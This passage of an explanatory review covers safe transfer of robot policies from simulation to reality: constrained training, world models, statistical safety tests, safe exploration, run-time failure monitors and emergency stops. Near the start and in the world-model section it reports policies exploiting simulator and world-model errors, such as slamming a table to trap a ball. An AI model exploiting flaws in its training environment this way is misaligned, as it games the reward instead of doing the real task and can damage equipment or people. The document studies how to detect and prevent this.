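The base policy did so badly in simulation because Yu and colleagues had deliberately made the simulated conditions harder than the real ones. Unconstrained training with FPO greatly raised the score in simulation but halved the score on the real robot. When the task was to push a ball into a goal, the policy learned to hit the table hard and trap the ball in a way that worked only with the simulator's contact physics. In the light-bulb task, it succeeded in 99.8% of simulated attempts, but on the real robot it could pull the whole stand off the table.

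RialTo's results depended on the strength of its penalty. When picking up a small cube, a weak penalty led to dangerous movements and a very strong one kept the base policy's mistakes. The best setting reached 60% on the real robot, against 100% for SCORE. Residual RL was safer, but it could only adjust the base policy's actions. It finished tasks 19.0% faster than the base policy on average, compared with 36.8% for SCORE.

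Yu and colleagues also prove that training within the support finds the best real policy that the support allows, if the simulator ranks all policies that are possible in reality in the right order. The theorem on reversals suggests that this condition will rarely hold exactly, because even supported actions leave plenty of room for slight variations. It probably failed in their own test of picking up the cube, where steering alone scored slightly higher than SCORE in simulation (97.6% and 96.6%) but succeeded in 15 of 20 real trials, while SCORE succeeded in all 20.

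The support also doesn't limit how often the robot may repeat an action. If an operator once pressed hard on the table, steering could make the robot press hard at every step. In theory, the support can even include every action. One of the paper's examples uses a base policy whose actions follow a normal distribution, which gives every number some chance. A builder still has to check which actions the network can produce.

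Training only on good demonstrations may make the base policy's support too narrow. Yu and colleagues compared two sets of 110 demonstrations for the cube task. The first contained only good grasps, while the second included 40 demonstrations in which the operator missed or dropped the cube and tried again. The two base policies performed equally well, but steering raised success to 40% with the first set and 100% with the second. Steering could also adapt a base policy that had learned to grasp bottles to carrots, with 67% success, because the policy sometimes pinched a bottle by the neck. It couldn't teach pinching to a base policy that had learned to grasp cups and never pinched anything.

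### Short imagined runs and doubtful video

Learned world models need further precautions because their errors grow as they build on their own earlier predictions. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains robot policies inside a model that generates video of what the robot's camera would see. In long runs, the video may show the robot grasping an object when the same movement would miss it in reality, and training then rewards that movement.

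WoVR starts some of its imagined runs shortly before the point where the base policy tends to fail. The model receives the first real frame of a recorded attempt and the last four frames before the critical moment, then continues from there. Because it doesn't have to generate all the frames leading up to the grasp, less error has built up by the time the outcome is decided.

WoVR also updates the world model once the policy has changed. Jiang and colleagues first train the model on 1,500 attempts by the base policy and improve the policy inside it. They then record 1,000 attempts by the improved policy and train the model further. Before this update, the success rate in the world model could keep rising while success in the test environment lagged behind, as one would expect from model exploitation. The update brought the two success rates closer together.

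On LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks used for testing, WoVR raised average success from 40.5% to 69.5% for a policy first trained on one demonstration per task. WMPO, an earlier method that trained in a fixed world model, reached 50.9% with the same number of recorded attempts. On a real Franka arm, success over three tasks rose from 51.1% to 80.0%, with 30 trials per task. On a less precise arm, the gain was smaller, from 15.5% to 28.9%.

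The short runs account for only a small part of this. On two of the four groups of LIBERO tasks, the full method reached 82.5%. Leaving out the starts near critical moments lowered this to 79.7%, and training the world model on 2,500 attempts by the base policy and none by the improved one lowered it to 77.5%. New data from the improved policy helped more than the choice of starting point, but collecting it means running a half-trained policy on the real robot. Jiang and colleagues give no bound on how much worse the final policy might be in reality.

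Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, keep the long runs but give less reward for parts that look unreliable. They train a network to score each eight-frame segment of generated video from 0 (reliable) to 1 (badly wrong). To train it, they generate video from recorded actions and compare it with the real camera footage, using measures of appearance, depth, motion and image quality. They then multiply the reward for a segment with score H by 1 − αH, where α sets the strength of the penalty.

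With α = 0.3, the value that worked best on two of three groups of tasks, even the worst possible score leaves 70% of the reward. The agent therefore still gets much more reward when the simulator wrongly reports a success than when it correctly reports a failure. The penalty also doesn't help when the simulator wrongly reports a failure, because a reward of zero stays at zero, so the agent may still stop using an action that would have worked.

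HaWMPO raised the average success rate on three groups of LIBERO tasks from 48.7% to 63.7%. Chen and colleagues report 60.9% for WoVR, but they ran it without updating the world model, which was the more useful of its two precautions in the tests above. On a real G1 robot, HaWMPO succeeded in 32 of 40 trials, compared with 29 for WoVR and 27 for the base policy. The three-trial difference between HaWMPO and WoVR is too small to show which is better. A builder could also combine the two methods.

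### Dividing data between dynamics and reward

Someone who trains a world model also has to divide a data budget between examples of what follows each action (the dynamics) and examples of rewards, which often require a person's judgement. In *On Training in Imagination*, Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) work out how to divide it.

They begin with a bound on the error in a policy's return:

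ε_rew/(1−γ) + Kε_dyn.

Here ε_rew and ε_dyn are the largest errors in the predicted reward and next state, and K is larger when small differences in the state have large effects later. The bound holds only if these effects, once discounted, fade over time, which excludes many unstable systems. Timor and colleagues then assume that each error falls as a power of the amount of data. Under that assumption, the best split makes spending on each kind of data proportional to its share of the bound multiplied by its exponent, which measures how fast the error falls.

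In a small artificial environment, error fell as a power of the amount of data, with exponents of 0.96 for reward and 0.11 for dynamics. Ten times as much data cut the reward error by about 89% but the dynamics error by only about 22%. At those rates, halving the reward error takes about twice as much data, while halving the dynamics error takes roughly 550 times as much. As the budget grows, a larger share of it should therefore go to dynamics, with only about 3.7 times as many reward labels for each tenfold increase in recorded transitions.

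These exponents come from one environment, and the theory predicts the direction of an effect better than its size. The bound held in all 525 cases that Timor and colleagues tested, but it was typically about 65 times the actual error. When they used the bound's theoretical constants in the rule for dividing data, the recommended ratio was typically almost 2,000 times too high in one set of tests.

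Cheap reward labels can be good enough if their errors are random, because random errors average out over many runs. But buying more labels doesn't remove consistent errors. If the people who label grasps always overrate a firm grip, the agent will learn to squeeze too hard.

### How much error to allow for

Each of these guarantees covers only the errors its designers allowed for. Reality may lie outside a robust MDP's uncertainty set, or SPiDR's simulators may all share the same error. Allowing for more errors makes the policy more cautious, until it avoids useful actions or no policy meets the safety requirements. When that happens, As and colleagues suggest either improving the simulator or learning carefully on the real machine.

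SPiDR sets its weight, λ, partly by trial on the real robot. It starts with a λ that makes the added cost about as large as the ordinary cost, then lowers it until the cost measured on the robot is just within the limit. If the starting value is high enough, the robot is safe from its first run and later runs only improve its performance. But the builder can't confirm from simulation alone that the starting value is high enough, and finding the lowest safe value means approaching the limit on a real machine. That is reasonable for a toy car but not for an operation on a patient, where the builder would have to keep the higher weight and certify the finished policy separately.

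Han and Feng instead propose adjusting the agent's caution during use. Their agent learns the whole range of possible returns and costs, not just the averages, so it can act on a pessimistic estimate or a neutral one without retraining. It starts out pessimistic, estimates from its first observations what kind of world it is in, and takes more risk as that estimate improves. The agent therefore doesn't have to keep the widest allowance for error forever, but it is only as safe as its judgement of how well it knows its surroundings. If it meets something outside all its training worlds, it could wrongly become confident that it is in one of them.

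## Deciding whether a trained policy may act in the real world

Careful training makes a policy more likely to be safe on the real machine, but someone still has to decide whether to switch it on. A good simulator score isn't enough to justify that decision, because part of the score may come from the simulator's errors. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) points out that a policy can also keep succeeding at its task in the real world while relying on an invalid safety assumption. For example, a robot might still deliver every cup after its stopping distance has doubled, and nobody would notice the change until a person stepped in front of it.

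A policy can become less safe in transfer even when its performance hardly changes. In *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (2026), a policy learned to fly a four-rotor drone past obstacles in one simulator, then flew 100 routes in a second, more detailed one. Its score for following the commanded speed differed by only 13.2% between the two, but the average deepest intrusion into an obstacle rose from 0.1 to 18.8 mm, and the worst was 97.1 mm. The paper suggests enlarging the obstacles by a matching margin during training. The same policy then flew 10 of the routes on a real drone and entered no obstacles.

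### What direct trials can prove

Ten clean flights prove very little about whether a policy is safe. If a policy fails in a fraction p of its runs, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1−p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. For more than a few dozen runs, the bound is close to 3/n. It is 26% after ten clean flights and 14% after 20.

Showing that a policy fails less than once in 1,000 runs takes about 3,000 trials with no failures, or about 4,700 with one. A policy that meets the standard can easily fail the test. If its true failure rate is one in 3,000, it has only a 37% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. For a 90% chance, its failure rate would have to be about one in 28,000.

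The team also has to fix the number of trials in advance and accept the result. Suppose a policy fails on average once in 1,000 runs and the team restarts the count after every failure. Each attempt has about a 5% chance of reaching 3,000 clean runs, so with 13 restarts the policy is more likely than not to pass. Retraining between attempts doesn't help unless it makes the policy safer. The result also holds only for the conditions of the trials. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns that success under calibrated conditions doesn't guarantee transfer to untested environments.

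Engineers can do some checks before putting a real machine at risk. *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (2022) added a more realistic "Lab" stage between the simulator and a real indoor robot. It proved lower bounds of 70–90% on expected performance and safety in unseen environments, though even a 90% bound allows many failures. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) allows a controller to run on hardware only if it has a mathematical certificate or has passed statistical verification, and pairs each verified controller with a region in which it may operate.

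Verification in a simulator can't detect that simulator's errors. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) therefore calculates a limit on how far off the simulator's average prediction can be for each state and action. These limits hold with a stated probability, and a designer can then require the controller to tolerate errors of that size.

### Testing a candidate on another policy's records

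Testing a policy in the real world exposes people and equipment to it before anyone knows whether it is safe. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) presents Dejavu, a method for evaluating a candidate policy before it takes any real action. The method requires a baseline policy that already runs the real machine safely.

1. The team trains a candidate in simulation, starting from the baseline policy, and then freezes it.
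2. The baseline policy keeps running the real machine while the team records its states, actions and costs.
3. A program reweights these records to estimate what the candidate's average cost would be.
4. The program calculates an upper bound on that cost and updates it as more records arrive.
5. If the bound falls to the cost limit, the candidate takes over and becomes the baseline for the next test. If the data budget runs out first, the team refuses the candidate and trains another.

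The estimate does not use the simulator, so the guarantee holds however bad the simulator is. Training in a bad simulator produces worse candidate policies, which fail or need more data to pass.

### How the weights work

The reweighting in Dejavu is called importance weighting. Suppose a baseline policy for a gripper presses gently in 80% of runs and firmly in 20%, while the candidate would press gently in 60% and firmly in 40%. In 100 recorded runs of the baseline, four of the 80 gentle presses and five of the 20 firm ones cause damage. Each gentle run gets a weight of 60/80 = 0.75 and each firm run a weight of 40/20 = 2. The baseline's damage rate is 9/100 = 0.09, and the candidate's estimated rate is (4 × 0.75 + 5 × 2)/100 = 0.13.

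In a longer task, the weight at each step is the product of the ratios up to that point. Writing ρ for the candidate's probability of the recorded action divided by the baseline's, the reweighted cost of a run is

ρ₀c₀ + γρ₀ρ₁c₁ + γ²ρ₀ρ₁ρ₂c₂ + …

If the baseline moves left half the time at each step and the candidate always moves left, the candidate chooses left twice as often, so a run of ten left moves gets a weight of 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Only one baseline run in 1,024 moves left ten times in a row, and every other run has a weight of 0 by the tenth step. The team would need thousands of runs to see a few that resemble the candidate's behaviour, and for 20 steps it would need millions.

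Small changes can also compound. A ratio of 1.1 at each of ten steps gives a weight of 2.6, and so does a ratio of 1.001 at each of about 960 steps. In practice some ratios are above 1 and others below, so they partly cancel. Tangri and Calliess penalise the candidate during training for departing from the baseline, which keeps the weights closer to 1. A large improvement then requires a series of smaller ones, each with its own test.

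An upper bound also requires a limit on how much a single run can count. In their experiments, Tangri and Calliess reduced every weight above e (about 2.72) to e.

### A bound that holds whenever one looks

A team that tests a candidate policy on live records will want to check the result as data come in. Ordinary confidence intervals don't allow this because they are valid only at a sample size fixed in advance, as *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (2022) explains. *Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (2021) had already used bounds that hold at every sample size for "gated deployment", in which a new policy waits in a staging area while the current one collects data. Both papers deal with one-step decisions, and Dejavu extends the idea to tasks with many steps.

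The bound comes from an imaginary game in which each run's reweighted cost is scaled to a number Y between 0 and 1, and somebody claims that the average of Y is m. A gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets before each run that Y will be below m. The run multiplies the money by 1 + λ(m − Y), where λ is the size of the bet. If the claim is true, the bets are fair and the chance that the gambler ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%, so reaching 20 units is good evidence that the claim is false.

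With m = 0.2 and λ = 1, each run without cost multiplies the money by 1.2, so 17 clean runs are enough. If one run has the highest possible cost, the gambler loses 80% of the money and needs 26 clean runs instead of 17. Dejavu's upper bound is the highest average that the gambler hasn't yet ruled out. The 5% covers the whole game, however long it lasts, so the team can check after every run and stop as soon as the candidate passes.

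Dejavu adds an allowance for costs after the recording stops. With γ = 0.99 and costs of up to 1 per step, the allowance is only 0.004 for a 1,000-step recording but about 37 for a 100-step one, so short recordings are useful only if the task ends when the recording does.

Tangri and Calliess also calculate how much data a test needs. On average, a safe candidate needs at least

2 ln(1/α) × Γ/s

runs to pass. Here α is the allowed error, s is the slack (how far the candidate's estimated cost lies below the limit), and Γ is roughly the highest reweighted cost a single run can have, minus the limit. For a 1,000-step task with γ = 0.99, a limit of 5 and weights capped at 2.72, Γ is about 267. With α = 5%, a candidate with an expected cost of 2 needs at least 530 runs, and one with an expected cost of 4 needs at least 1,600. If the designer raised the cap to 1,024 to allow bolder changes, the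 candidate with a cost of 2 would need at least 200,000.

### Spreading the allowed error over many tests

A team that keeps improving its policy will run many tests. If each has a 5% chance of letting an unsafe candidate through, the chances add up to 100% after 20 tests, which leaves no overall guarantee. Tangri and Calliess instead set one budget for the total chance of error over the machine's whole lifetime and divide it among the tests. In their simplest schedule, test k, counting from 0, gets 1/((k+1)(k+2)) of the budget. With a budget of 5%, the first three tests get 2.5%, 0.83% and 0.42%, and the total never exceeds 5% however many tests follow.

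Stricter tests need more data, but the amount grows only with the logarithm of 1/α, where α is the allowed error. The hundredth test has an allowed error of about 0.0005%, yet it needs only about 3.3 times as much data as the first, other things being equal.

When a candidate passes, Dejavu gives its share of the error budget to the next test. This is valid because passing a safe candidate uses none of the allowed error, while passing an unsafe one has already broken the guarantee, so later tests can't break it again. During a long run of promotions, each test's allowed error settles at about 65% of the budget instead of shrinking towards zero. When a candidate fails, Dejavu keeps the records for testing the next one. It has to set the allowed errors for all the tests on a set of records before collecting them, so that the data can't influence how strict the tests are.

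### Results on three benchmarks

Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three tasks, repeating each one 20 times. In HalfCheetahVelocity, a simulated runner tries to go fast without exceeding a speed limit. In PointGoal, a robot looks for a goal among 16 hazards, and in IcyLake, an agent crosses a frozen lake of 4 × 4 tiles.

| Task | What costs 1 per step | Cost limit | Average steps in the target environment | Average weight left after capping |
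|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetahVelocity | Moving faster than 3.21 m/s | 5 | 9.57 million | 80% |
| PointGoal | Being in a hazard | 8 | 8.65 million | 92% |
| IcyLake | Being on an icy tile | 1.4 | 0.80 million | 98% |

The target environments that stood in for reality were simulations too. Tangri and Calliess deliberately made the training simulator too optimistic. On IcyLake, for example, moves succeeded half the time in the training simulator but only 30–40% of the time in the target. PointGoal's target environment delayed every action by one step, while its training simulator had no delay.

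The allowed chance that at least one deployed policy would exceed the cost limit was 10%, with 2.5 percentage points of that assigned to the first policy. Dejavu stayed within this allowance on all three tasks. Twenty repetitions can't confirm this very precisely, since even 20 without a failure would leave an upper bound of 14% on the chance of failure.

Dejavu also earned more reward than the other safe methods. HCPI, a 2015 test that fixes the amount of data in advance, was safe but hardly improved on the first policy. SPiDR, the method of As and colleagues, was also safe but earned less reward, and Tangri and Calliess had to tune its caution for each target environment. CPO, which learns directly in the target environment, earned the most reward but often deployed policies that broke the limit.

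The main drawback is the amount of data required. The 9.57 million steps on HalfCheetahVelocity correspond to about 9,600 full runs, spread over as many as 50 tests. If each run were a surgical operation, a hospital that performed 500 a year would need about 19 years to complete them.

### What the guarantee takes for granted

Dejavu needs a safe baseline policy, and a new kind of machine may not have one. In the two robot tasks, Tangri and Calliess trained the baseline in simulation with a much stricter limit (0.5 instead of 5 on HalfCheetahVelocity, and 1 instead of 8 on PointGoal), then checked it on 256 runs in the target environment. They had chosen the stricter limits by trying policies in the most adverse version of that environment. On a real machine, those trials could cause harm, so a team would still have to test its first policy directly.

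The baseline also has to act partly at random, with known probabilities. If it never takes an action that the candidate would take, its records contain no evidence about that action. A conventional controller that always gives the same response in the same state is therefore unsuitable unless engineers add some randomness, which might make it less safe. A human operator's records are hard to use because nobody knows how likely the operator was to choose each movement.

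The proof assumes that no weight reaches the cap, but in the experiments some did. Capping underestimates the candidate's cost, so an unsafe policy could pass. The average weight should be exactly 1, so the 80% on HalfCheetahVelocity means that capping removed a fifth of it. If that much were missing at every step, the estimate could be up to 20 too low, which is four times the cost limit. The actual error was probably much smaller, because that worst case requires the highest possible cost at every step of the affected runs. Still, a team can't rely on the theorem when capping removes this much weight.

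The team must not use the test records to train or choose the candidate, but it can easily do so by accident. An engineer breaks this rule by using last week's records to correct the simulator's friction, training a candidate in that simulator and then testing the candidate on the same records. Someone who notices why a candidate failed the test and trains the next one to avoid that problem also breaks it. In both cases, the team can collect new records for the test.

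Dejavu also assumes that the runs are independent and that the distribution of starting states and the dynamics stay the same. Tangri and Calliess acknowledge that many real systems run without resets and change over time. For example, a bound calculated from records made with a new motor may be wrong once the motor has worn.

### Rare disasters

Even when every assumption holds, Dejavu limits only the average cost, so it can allow rare disasters. With γ = 0.99 and costs of at most 1 per step, the worst possible run has a total discounted cost of about 100. A policy that did the most harm possible in 4% of its runs and none in the rest would average about 4, and could still meet a limit of 5.

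A designer can instead give a disaster a cost of 1 and everything else a cost of 0. Without discounting, the average cost then equals the probability of a disaster, and the limit could be 0.001. But by the formula above, with the cap at 2.72 and α = 5%, even a candidate that never causes a disaster would need at least 16,000 baseline runs to pass. That is over five times the 3,000 disaster-free trials needed in a direct test, although the baseline runs don't expose anyone to the candidate.

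*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses the same weakness in training. It extends an existing method that limits expected total cost so that it can also limit what happens over a whole run, such as the probability of ever leaving a safe region. If the first policy is safe, the method guarantees with high probability that every later policy during training is safe too. The paper also reports using policies trained this way on real robots without further training.

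### Learning on the real machine

Once a policy is deployed, its builders may want it to learn from real experience. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) defines safe exploration as requiring every policy used during learning to be safe, including the final one. The agent also can't avoid a violation by ending the attempt just before it happens. A car heading for a wall at full speed is already unsafe, even if it hasn't touched anything yet.

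*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) introduces SOOPER, a method that keeps a cautious policy from the simulator as a fallback. Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the robot takes the action and the cautious policy then takes over. If the total reaches the budget, the cautious policy takes control at once. For example, if the budget is 10 and the robot has already used 4, then, ignoring discounting, it may take an action with an estimated future cost of 5 but not one with 7.

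SOOPER makes these estimates with a world model learned from the real runs, and adds a penalty wherever the model is uncertain. It also trains the new policy inside this model. An imagined run ends whenever the cautious policy would have to step in, and the agent then receives a low estimate of the reward the cautious policy would earn from there. The agent therefore learns to avoid triggering the cautious policy if it can safely do better. A bonus for visiting situations where the model is uncertain leads the agent to collect data that later allows bolder actions.

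Wendl and colleagues prove that the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode, with high probability, and that the average shortfall from the best safe policy shrinks with more episodes. Unlike Dejavu's guarantee, this one depends on the simulator. The cautious policy must be safe in every world the designers consider possible, and the real world must be one of them. The proof also requires smooth dynamics with known limits on how quickly they change, and a model that does not understate its uncertainty. In practice, SOOPER measures uncertainty by the disagreement among several neural networks, and nobody has proved that this measure is always large enough.

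SOOPER stayed within its cost limit throughout tests on five simulated tasks whose dynamics differed from those in training. Wendl and colleagues then tried it on a real remote-controlled racing car, which was controlled at 60 steps per second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five repetitions, SOOPER ended with about twice the reward of the cautious policy and met the safety constraint throughout learning. Its limit also applies to expected cost, and the team leaves stricter limits for particular states to future work.

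Other researchers have sought similar guarantees for agents that adapt to a new setting. *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (2026) trains a policy on a family of related tasks and aims to keep it safe while it adapts to a new one. It notes that one earlier method guaranteed a safe final policy but didn't address safety during the exploration that led to it. Han and Feng prove a limit on their adaptive agent's real-world cost, with an extra allowance that depends on how much real data the agent has.

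Further training can also make a good policy worse. *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2026) studied this in more than 100 training runs on a robotic arm, a four-legged robot and a racing car. The usual method trains a second network, the critic, to estimate future reward, and adjusts the policy to raise that estimate. When training moves to the real robot, the critic hasn't yet adapted to the new data and can make the policy worse. The paper's remedy is to keep the earlier training data, delay the changes to the policy and make them smaller. This makes learning more reliable but doesn't guarantee safety, so a team that uses it without a fallback should treat each updated policy as a new candidate.

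## Detecting during operation that the model no longer fits

After a policy has passed its tests, a cable may stretch or a patient's tissue may be stiffer than any in the records, and the policy will keep choosing actions as if nothing had changed. A run-time monitor is a program that looks for such changes while the agent works. According to *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), monitoring can be used on more complex systems than advance verification, but its guarantees are weaker.

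### What a monitor can measure

One sign that a model no longer fits is that the world doesn't respond as the model predicted. Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, trained a world model on successful demonstrations of surgical tasks. It scores how surprising the resulting camera frame is, given four past frames and the next four commands. The alarm threshold is the highest score in 19 successful runs of the policy. Another successful run under the same conditions has at most a 5% chance of raising a false alarm, because each of the 20 runs is equally likely to have the highest score.

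Engineers can also train several policies on the same data and measure how much their outputs differ. In *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification*, Thompson, Koe and colleagues (2025) did this with five networks that learned in simulation to pull tissue into a given shape. On real chicken muscle, the amount of disagreement hardly distinguished successful runs from failed ones. The change in disagreement over the first step was much more informative, because it fell further in successful runs.

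Another option is to flag images that look unlike the training data. Huang and colleagues compared all three signals on 320 failed runs and 80 successful ones, from two simulated tasks and two on a real robot. Each method in the table raised a false alarm in 2.5% of the successful runs.

| Failure | Caught by surprise | Caught by unfamiliar images | Caught by disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 320 failed runs | 95.6% | 61.9% | 32.2% |
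| Blood on the lens (needle task) | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Needle dropped | 20 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Needle slipping in the gripper | 20 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Gripper drifting sideways with a ring | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Tube misaligned for insertion | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Checking for unfamiliar images misses failures in which every image looks ordinary. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) warns that checks on single samples can miss errors that build up over many steps. Disagreement between policies doesn't reveal mistakes they all share. Measuring surprise works less well if the scene was already abnormal when the eight-frame window began, since what follows may be normal for that scene. It also depends on the camera's position. The 95.6% came from a camera on the robot's wrist, and a fixed camera caught only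 46.2%.

A policy can be confident and still fail. *CheckVLA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared a policy's uncertainty with a world model's check on the results of the policy's actions in simulated household tasks. The policy was confident in about 74% of the runs that failed. The world model flagged most of these, but 25% of all failures triggered neither signal.

Joint sensors can show whether the arm is following its planned path. This catches a jammed joint but can miss a needle that has slipped out of the gripper, because the arm can still follow its path without it. Cable-driven surgical instruments also deviate slightly from their commands in normal use, so a tight limit on deviation would cause false alarms.

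Test scores can make a monitor look more useful than it is. In many tests, a run ends as soon as the robot succeeds, while failed runs continue until time is up. In *EgoOddball*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) showed that a timer that uses no sensor data can score well on such tests by raising an alarm after most successful runs would have ended. On a task called PushT, the timer reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of failures and successes judged correctly) of 0.971, against 0.712 for FIPER, a published monitor. Among runs still going a quarter of the way through, FIPER scored 0.533, barely better than guessing. Huang and colleagues reduce this problem by timing each alarm from the start of the failure. The average delay was 0.98 seconds, which may still be too long if the tool is cutting.

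### Blind spots

These monitors have little evidence of some errors, because the agent's description of the world leaves out the relevant fact. *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car trained in a simulator without emergency vehicles. The car cannot tell an ambulance from a big white car, so it drives on when it should pull over. Policies trained on the same description will agree, and the scene will look familiar.

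A car can't learn to yield to ambulances from more simulation if the simulated world has none, because driving on is always correct there. Real experience wouldn't be enough either, since the car must treat situations with and without an ambulance alike until it can tell them apart. Ramakrishnan and colleagues define an observation as a blind spot if the agent's action would be unacceptable in at least one real state that produces it. They leave the policy unchanged and train a second model to predict blind spots, so that the agent can ask for help.

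The training data come from a person who can see the true state. In corrections, the person watches the agent and marks its unacceptable actions. In demonstrations, the person does the task, and the agent notes where it would have acted differently. A single unacceptable action proves that an observation is a blind spot, but no number of acceptable actions can prove that it is safe. Demonstrations are harder to interpret, because the agent's action may differ from the person's and still be acceptable.

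An algorithm first estimates how reliable the labels are and how common blind spots are. A classifier then uses these estimates to generalize to observations that nobody has labelled. This works only if blind spots correlate with something the agent can see. Ambulances, for example, tend to be large and white. If a fragile blood vessel lay under tissue that looked like any other, the agent would have to ask about all such tissue.

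Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested the method on two simple video games. In one, based on Flappy Bird, a bird has to fly low near copper pipes and high near steel ones, but the agent can't see what a pipe is made of. The table shows the results when the person objected only to serious mistakes.

| How the agent decides when to ask | Average reward | How often it asks |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | −316 | 0% |
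| Learned from demonstrations | −186 | 23% |
| Learned from demonstrations with a later review | −373 | 5% |
| Learned from corrections | −125 | 14% |
| Always asks | 13 | 100% |

In the review, the person checked every difference and cleared the harmless ones. This made the labels more accurate, but the agent performed worse. The expert had never flown into danger, so the data held few real warnings, and the false ones had at least made the agent ask for help more often. Corrections have a similar gap, because the person steers the agent away before it reaches the worst states. Ramakrishnan and colleagues partly filled this gap by extending each warning to the states likely to come next, which brought the reward closer to the maximum.

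In these tests, a program that knew the best action took the place of the person. Real people react late and make mistakes, so an agent could attach a correction to the wrong action.

### Cutting a plan short

Many robot policies plan a whole sequence of movements from one set of images and carry it out before using new ones. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Divergence Horizon Decision for Reliable Dual-Arm Surgical Subtask Manipulation*, built a rule for deciding how much of each sequence to trust. Their policy turns random numbers into up to 25 movements for a two-armed surgical robot. The rule alters the numbers slightly, generates a second sequence and measures the distance between the two at each step:

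δᵢ = ‖Aᵢ⁽¹⁾ − Aᵢ⁽²⁾‖.

The robot carries out the first sequence only up to the point where δ exceeds a fixed limit or grows too sharply from one step to the next. It then takes new images and plans again. For example, if the values of δ are 0.01, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.08, and δ may not more than triple in one step, the robot would make three movements and replan.

The rule raised success from 11 to 12 of 20 trials at picking up a needle and passing it between the arms, and from 11 to 16 of 20 at lifting and cutting off a piece of artificial tissue. Shorter plans alone may account for much of this improvement. In a separate comparison with ten runs per setting, the robot completed the cutting stage in 40% of runs with the longest plans, 60% with the best fixed length and 70% with the rule.

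The method is meant to catch unreliable movements, but it doesn't compare the plan with what the robot does. Both sequences come from the same network before the robot moves, so the rule can't detect a mistake they share. If the tissue slips halfway through a sequence, the policy can't respond until it receives the next images.

### Rolling back to a safe point

*SafeLoop* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a warning system to a robot policy without changing the policy. One network receives recent camera images, the arm's position and the next proposed action. It predicts how likely a hazard is and how soon it would happen, with separate estimates for the arm (such as a collision) and for objects (such as a dropped cup).

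About once a second, another network uses these predictions to choose whether to continue, save the arm's position as a safe point, or roll back. In a rollback, the arm follows a path checked for collisions to the saved point with the lowest predicted risk. The policy then tries again and may take a different route, because its actions are partly random.

Lou and colleagues tried SafeLoop on three real tasks (folding cloth, stacking cups and putting a toy in a drawer), with 25 runs each. It cut hazards by about 78% on average without reducing task success. They had trained the second network entirely in simulation, but the first needed labelled images from the real robot.

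In 384 simulated runs with one of the policies, the share of runs with an arm hazard fell from 20.8% to 5.2%, and the share with an object hazard fell from 30.2% to 6.8%. Choosing a new action on the spot resulted in shares of 16.6% and 13.5%, since an arm that is already wedged may have no good action available. A version that halted at every predicted hazard almost never finished a task.

A "safe point" here is only a position with low predicted risk, and nobody has proved it safe. Rolling back returns the arm to that position but does not undo changes to its surroundings. A dropped cup stays on the floor, a cut remains, and an arm that backs away while still gripping tissue will pull on it. A policy that consistently makes the same mistake may repeat it after each rollback.

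### What to do after an alarm

Armstrong's agent can safely stop when it suspects interference, because its patient is simulated and the operators can start again. But stopping a real machine can cause harm. A legged robot that freezes mid-stride may fall over, as *Physical AI* points out. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) therefore treats whether a robot can safely make an emergency stop from its current state as a separate question.

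Suppose a surgical robot is holding a fold of fat away from the kidney when the alarm sounds. If the arm freezes, the gripper keeps the tissue under tension, and the force may rise as the patient breathes. If the power goes off, the gripper may let go, and the tissue could spring back against a blade or cover a bleeding vessel. The international machinery standard IEC 60204-1 distinguishes three kinds of stop: cutting the power immediately, stopping under control and then cutting the power, and stopping with the power still on. The safest choice here may be to ease the tension and lower the tissue before stopping.

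A surgical robot's cutting tool may need its own off switch, because freezing the arms alone could leave a live tool resting against tissue. *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (2026) describes a robot for removing kidney tumours, tested on artificial kidneys. An assistant can freeze the robot's arms, which then hold the tools still, and can separately unplug the electric cutting tool.

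*ARC-2* (2026), a proposal for keeping AI systems within regulations, would have the machine slow down and finish its current action at a safe intermediate point, such as with the patient back in a supported position, before handing over to a person. This is sensible if the machine can still complete the action safely, but an alarm may mean that it can't.

Another response is to switch to a simpler controller that engineers have verified, as SOOPER does with its cautious policy. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) sets out an order of fallbacks. The robot first tries a braking manoeuvre that engineers have checked for every state in its intended operating range. If that fails, it reverses to an earlier state, then searches for a new plan, and finally calls a person. But if the alarm sounded because the floor is more slippery than the engineers' model allows, the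 robot may not brake as expected.

In 40 trials on chicken and beef tissue, Thompson and colleagues' robot would have failed 52.5% of the time by itself, but only 5% of trials failed when it could ask a person to finish the task. The person has to be ready, though, and *Physical AI* notes that the robot needs a safe way to wait if the handover takes longer than the remaining safety margin.

### Why most alarms would be false

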